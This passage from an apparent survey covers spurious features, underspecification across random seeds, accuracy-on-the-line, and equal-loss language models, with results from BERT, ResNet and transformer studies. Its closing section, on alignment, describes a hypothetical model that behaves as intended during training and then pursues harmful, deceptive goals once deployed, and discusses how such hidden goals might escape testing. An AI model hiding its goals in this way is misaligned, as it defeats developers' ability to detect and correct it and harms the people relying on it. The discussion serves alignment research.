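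Because the spurious feature is large, a small weight on it produces a large margin. The model then fits the minority using the noise features. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights changes that example's output in proportion to about 300, but changes a typical other example's output only in proportion to √300, or about 17. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the spurious feature than on the perfect one if the minority is small enough, the spurious feature is large enough and there are enough noise features. The harm that Sagawa and colleagues attribute to overparameterisation can therefore occur without it, as long as the classifier can separate the training data.

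Puli and colleagues propose a different inductive bias, towards equal margins on all examples. Relying on a spurious feature makes margins larger in the majority than in the minority, while a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin. In their linear task with fewer features than examples, they prove that only the core feature can do so. One way to encourage equal margins is to add a penalty on the squared output to the loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy over two runs:

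| Dataset | ERM, tuned with group labels | With penalty, tuned with group labels | ERM, tuned without | With penalty, tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8 ± 9.4% | 81.4 ± 2.5% | 57.5 ± 5.8% | 70.3 ± 0.3% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8 ± 2.4% | 80.5 ± 1.4% | 69.1 ± 2.1% | 78.7 ± 1.4% |
| CivilComments | 60.1 ± 0.4% | 69.9 ± 1.1% | 60.7 ± 1.5% | 67.8 ± 1.3% |

These networks are overparameterised, so many solutions have equal margins and the uniqueness proof does not apply. The argument also depends on a core feature that always predicts the label correctly. The original ColoredMNIST contains wrong labels, so no classifier based on shape alone could give every training example the same positive margin.

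### Core features that are harder to learn

In the linear tasks, both features were equally simple. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer ReLU network in which the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, while a third input usually matches the label. SGD learns the third input first, and this slows its learning of the true rule. If the share of examples in the minority, where the third input doesn't match the label, shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy on the minority tends to zero, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the rule without the spurious input. If the share stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the rule without forgetting the spurious feature.

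Imbalance can even help a network to learn the harder rule. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to say whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. The spurious feature was whether the largest integer is odd or even. The table gives the share of 30 runs that at some point classified every test example correctly when the spurious feature was always wrong:

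| Training examples on which the spurious feature is right | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang suggest that the larger network quickly fits the majority through the spurious feature, after which those examples produce almost no gradient. The misclassified minority would then dominate training and push the network towards the true rule. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it by intervening on the gradients. In the two-layer networks at 90%, minority gradients were on average 17 times as large as majority gradients at the end of training. Under stronger weight decay, 15 of the 21 successful runs at 90% later returned to the spurious feature.

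The same change from balanced groups to a ratio of 9 to 1 made one architecture fail and the other succeed. Although the task is small and synthetic, this result rules out any general formula that predicts worst-group accuracy from the group ratio alone.

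## Trained models with equal test scores

Training runs with the same architecture, data and optimiser can produce different models, as with Chou and Hoang's transformers. Two groups of studies have compared models with equal scores under P, and their results seem to conflict. In the first, copies of one model that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes all random choices in training, scored alike under P but very differently under Q. In the second, very different kinds of model that scored alike under P usually scored alike under Q too.

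### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

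On new MNLI pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. They would have agreed on at most 73% if their errors had been independent, so the copies also made largely the same mistakes.

The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut that works well on MNLI is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. When this gave the right answer on HANS, every copy scored at least 93%. When it gave the wrong answer, scores ranged from 5% to 55%, and the range was even wider for some types of sentence:

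| Type | Example of a false implication | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | The nurse called the pilot → The pilot called the nurse | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Preposition | The guard behind the pilot saw the nurse → The nurse saw the pilot | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Conjunction | The nurse saw the pilot and the guard → The pilot saw the guard | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The nurse was helped by the pilot → The nurse helped the pilot | 0% | 1% | 4% |

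Random guessing would score 50%. A distribution shift does not always make the copies behave differently. Nearly all of them failed on nearly all of the passive sentences, so this error came from something they had in common, such as the pretrained weights or the MNLI data.

Some variation between seeds is only noise from a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on another sentence task. The test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of the error on the underlying distribution was 0.21 points. Such noise can't explain the results on HANS, where the scores on swapped sentences had a standard deviation of 17 points. Even with as few as 100 independent sentences of one type, the noise would have a standard deviation of at most 5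 points.

Models can score equally on MNLI but very differently on HANS because MNLI contains few of the sentences on which they differ. If swaps made up 0.1% of MNLI, a 66-point difference between two copies on swaps would account for less than 0.07 points of difference in their overall scores.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT's training loss has many equally attractive local minima, so which one a run reaches depends on chance. A later study of the same 100 copies by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. Copies that did well on the word-overlap sentences and copies that failed on them lay in separate basins of the loss, meaning that the loss rises along the straight line between the weights of a copy from one group and a copy from the other.

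### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors with nearly the same risk under P. It contrasts this with a structural failure, in which the best predictor under P has to use a spurious feature. The original ColoredMNIST is a structural case, because its wrong labels make colour a better predictor than shape. All runs that succeed under P should therefore fail in the same way under Q. In an underspecified problem, some of the predictors with the best score under P also do well under Q, but there is no reason for training to select them.

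Their simplest example is an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

so early case counts reveal only this difference. With β = 1.2 and D = 1, the rate is 0.2 per day, and it is also 0.2 with β = 0.25 and D = 20. The standard equations then predict that at most 1.5% of the population will be infected at once in the first case and 48% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the search started.

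They also tested networks of practical size. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with different seeds, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, varying the seed and the starting weights of the last layer. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, disagreement between two copies | BiT, accuracy | BiT, disagreement between two copies |
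|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1% | 16.0% | 86.2 ± 0.1% | 6.4% |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2% | 50.9% | 52.0 ± 0.5% | 25.3% |

Two copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ObjectNet but labeled half of the images differently. Some of these disagreements were between two wrong labels, since ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Scores varied more on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points around a mean of 19.7%. Pretraining on more data halved the disagreement on ObjectNet.

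The HANS result also held up in a larger version of BERT, with 340 million parameters. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the model five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, and its rank correlation with accuracy on HANS was only 0.07. The pretraining seed mattered too, as McCoy and colleagues had suspected. The models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on rating how similar two sentences are, but the correlation between their gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

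The medical evidence is more mixed. Ten copies of a classifier for eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera not used in the training data than on the ordinary test set. Ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions also varied more on some skin types, but for most of those skin types the difference could be sampling noise.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy under Q against its accuracy under P, after applying the probit function Φ⁻¹ to both. This function turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations of a Gaussian, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On many shifts, the points lay close to a line:

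Φ⁻¹(accuracy under Q) = slope × Φ⁻¹(accuracy under P) + intercept

The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for:

| Training data | Deployment data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a new test set made by the original procedure | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with added fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, another remade test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
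| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new locations, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

Changing the size of the model, the amount of training data or the length of training moved a model along the line but rarely off it. For CIFAR-10.1, the line lies below the diagonal. With the slope and intercept fitted in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a model that scores 95% on CIFAR-10 should score 88% on the new images, and one that scores 85% should score 74%. These predictions are far more precise than the general bounds on error, which allow a wide range of accuracies under Q. The pattern also suggests that, on such shifts, the many differences in inductive bias between these models hardly affect average accuracy once accuracy under P is fixed.

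### Equal accuracy with different errors

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which such a line appears. The inputs with label +1 form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions with centre μ and standard deviation σ, and those with label −1 form another around −μ. In deployment, the centre becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1 then satisfies

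Φ⁻¹(accuracy under P) = θ·μ/σ

Φ⁻¹(accuracy under Q) = (α/γ) × θ·μ/σ + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d. The last term is then close to zero, and all linear classifiers fall on a line with slope α/γ.

The classifiers in this result can still disagree on individual inputs. For example, when α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy under P has 87.5% accuracy under Q. If two such classifiers have perpendicular weight vectors, their errors are independent within each class, so they disagree on 9.5% of inputs under P and on 22% under Q. Their scores remain equal because each is right on about half of the inputs where they disagree.

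The line depends on Δ being independent of the models. If an adversary chooses Δ to point directly against the first classifier's weights, that classifier's accuracy falls to 74% while the second's stays at 87.5%. D'Amour and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with random, fixed hidden units. A small shift aimed at one network can triple its error but barely affect an equally good network with different random units.

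HANS is closer to this second kind of shift. Its designers chose sentences on which a rule that models were likely to learn gives the wrong answer, though they did not target any particular copy of BERT. ObjectNet and CIFAR-10.1 mix many kinds of image, so one copy's advantage on some images can offset its disadvantage on others.

A toy calculation shows how strong this cancellation can be. Suppose the deployment inputs come in 100 equally common kinds, and for each kind, a copy has an independent 50% chance of getting every input right and otherwise gets every input wrong. Two copies disagree on half of the inputs on average, but the standard deviation of overall accuracy across copies is 5 percentage points. With 10,000 kinds, it is half a percentage point. On a test that contains a single kind, every copy scores either 0% or 100%.

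Two findings are consistent with this. D'Amour and colleagues compared 100 copies of BERT on a dozen tests of language understanding, and found that a copy's score on one test was usually a poor predictor of its score on another, unless both tested the same weakness. Miller and colleagues built test sets from altered versions of a few CIFAR-10 images, so the sets had less variety than their size suggested. Accuracy under Q then varied more from model to model.

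Baek and colleagues directly measured agreement between pairs of neural networks, plotting the share of inputs that both networks labeled the same under Q against the share under P. When the networks' accuracies under P and Q fell on a line, their agreement rates fell on almost the same line. According to their fit, two networks that agree on 95% of CIFAR-10 should agree on about 89% of CIFAR-10.1, so their disagreement roughly doubles. This match is specific to neural networks, since random forests and other classical methods follow the line for accuracy but a different one for agreement.

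Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an engineer can use unlabelled deployment data to check whether a line exists and to estimate accuracy from it. On shifts with a clear line, the estimates were within 2 points of the true accuracy on average. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to large pretrained models.

### Shifts on which the line weakens or reverses

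Miller and colleagues also found shifts where accuracy under P and accuracy after the shift do not fall on a clear line. In Camelyon17, a network detects tumours in tissue slides, and the test slides come from a hospital outside the training set. Models with 95% accuracy under P scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from the new hospital. The variation remained after averaging over ten runs of each model, so random seeds do not fully explain it. Baek and colleagues reported an R² of 0.26 for accuracy on this dataset and 0.23 for agreement, so an engineer could have taken the weak linear fit for agreement as a warning.

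Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. A possible reason, based on the theoretical model, is that noise that is equally strong in all directions changes the shape of the data cloud as well as its size. Miller and colleagues therefore tried noise with the same covariance as the images, and R² rose to 0.93.

Pretraining sometimes moves models off the line. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 images without training on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy on a remade test set than the line predicts. Pretrained models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 fell on the usual line. On the wildlife photographs, fine-tuned models followed a different line from those trained from scratch, and the strength of weight decay affected it.

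The relation can even reverse. Suppose a core feature gives the right label 85% of the time under both distributions, and a spurious one does so 95% of the time under P and 50% under Q. A model that follows the spurious feature on a random share s of inputs, and the core feature on the rest, has

accuracy under P = 85% + 10s points

accuracy under Q = 85% − 35s points

Each point gained under P then costs 3.5 points under Q.

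Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such trade-offs in Camelyon17 and, to different extents, in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. For Camelyon17, they took ten networks trained with different seeds, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten epochs. Within nearly every network, longer retraining raised accuracy under P slightly and lowered it under Q.

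They attribute the absence of such patterns in earlier studies to the choice of models. When they kept only the classifiers from the tenth epoch and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with equal accuracy under P and varied accuracy under Q. The trade-off was clearest when they trained 24 last layers at once with a penalty for relying on the same features. Some of these layers had higher accuracy under Q and lower accuracy under P than any produced by ordinary training, so selecting models by their validation score under P would discard them.

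With ordinary training, the differences under P were small and clearer for some networks than others, so the evidence for a trade-off there is weaker. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that a trade-off can arise when noisy labels are combined with many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label. They prove a lower bound on the error under Q for linear classifiers in this setting.

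Different models can also fail in similar ways. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, trained more than 2,000 models with 17 approaches to recover properties such as shape, size and colour from images. In one kind of test, a model might train on small hearts and large squares, then be tested on large hearts and small squares. All the approaches struggled, including those with built-in symmetries and those with pretraining. When a property took a value outside the training range, the models tended to predict one inside it, although they still recognised the other properties fairly well. Using different architectures did not produce the differences in inductive bias that the task required.

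### Language models with equal loss

A language model of the usual kind assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), given the tokens so far. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that even a perfect test loss leaves important behaviour of such a model undetermined. If p is the true distribution over texts and q the model's, the test loss exceeds its lowest possible value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

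KL(p, q) = Σ p(text) × log(p(text)/q(text))

A text that never occurs under p contributes nothing to the sum. Two models can therefore both reach a divergence of zero and still differ in how they continue an opening that never occurs under p. No amount of data from p can distinguish them, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

Their example is a language whose only sentences are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. Two rules describe it: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. The opening abaa breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training. A model given this opening can still satisfy the first rule by adding two b's.

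Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on this language and gave them openings of eight letters that broke the second rule. The transformers balanced the letters in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 seeds, compared with none before training. The researchers then trained one model with additional examples that encouraged balancing and another with examples that discouraged it. Both reached the same minimal test loss as the original transformers, but they balanced the letters at very different rates. The additional examples lay outside the test distribution, so the experiment shows that test loss does not measure this difference, but not that ordinary training would produce both models. The 43.7% rate comes from the inductive bias of ordinary training. The choice of optimiser may affect it, as with the transformers that learned to count around a circle.

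Few prompts are strictly impossible in real text, but very rare ones have almost the same effect. Suppose a prompt has a probability of one in a billion, and p gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and a wrong answer 0.1. A model that swaps these two probabilities and otherwise matches p has a divergence of about 2.5 billionths of a bit, yet it assigns the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 every time it gets that prompt.

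Reizinger and colleagues apply this construction to in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Earlier work proved a model that exactly matches a certain kind of training distribution will learn in context if the prompt contains enough examples. They show that for any positive divergence and any sufficiently long prompt, another model within that divergence of p gives the wrong answer. Long prompts of this form are so rare under p that changing their answers barely affects the loss. They constructed this model by hand, and the proof does not imply that training would find it.

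Even models that are equal on every input can differ after further training. Take a predictor with four weights,

f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂

and two sets of starting values, both with b₁ = b₂ = 0. In the first, a₁ = 10 and a₂ = 1, and in the second, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 10. Both predictors return 0 for every input. Now fine-tune both by gradient descent on the earlier example with two coinciding features. The coefficient of each feature grows roughly in proportion to the square of its a, so the first model ends near 0.99x₁ + 0.01x₂ and the second near 0.01x₁ + 0.99x₂. On the new input (1, 0), they predict 0.99 and 0.01.

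Reizinger and colleagues make the same point about language models. Two sets of weights can define the same model, and so get identical results on every benchmark, yet one may need much less data for fine-tuning than the other. If two sets of weights give the same predictions on every input, they will agree under any shift in inputs as long as the weights stay fixed, but they may differ after further training.

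### Why alignment researchers ask the question

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats inductive bias as part of this problem. In the worst case it describes, a model behaves in training just like one with the intended goal, then pursues harmful goals once deployed. The two models would have the same training loss, so only inductive bias could determine which one training produces.

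The agenda's research questions include which choices of optimiser and architecture favour helpful over deceptive behaviour, how much of a model's generalisation depends on its random starting weights, and whether measurements such as the local learning coefficient can reveal changes in a model's honesty during training. According to the agenda, most explanations of failures outside the training distribution come after the fact. It calls for theories that could have predicted those failures.

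The experiments with equal test scores bear on these questions only indirectly. They show that one training procedure can produce models that follow different rules, and that ordinary test scores may not reveal the difference. But the rules concerned word order, images and counts of letters, and none of the experiments measured a goal. Most of the models were also far smaller than current language models.

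Testing for a hidden goal is harder than testing for a shortcut. HANS tests for a rule that researchers already suspected, using sentences on which that rule fails. When a goal is unknown, nobody knows in advance which inputs would distinguish it from the intended one. Comparing several copies of a model on unlabelled deployment inputs, as Baek and colleagues do, requires no such knowledge. This could expose goals that differ between copies, if the inputs include situations in which those goals lead to different actions, but it would miss a goal that all the copies share. On the passive sentences in HANS, any two of the 100 copies of BERT agreed at least 92% of the time, and nearly all of their answers were wrong.
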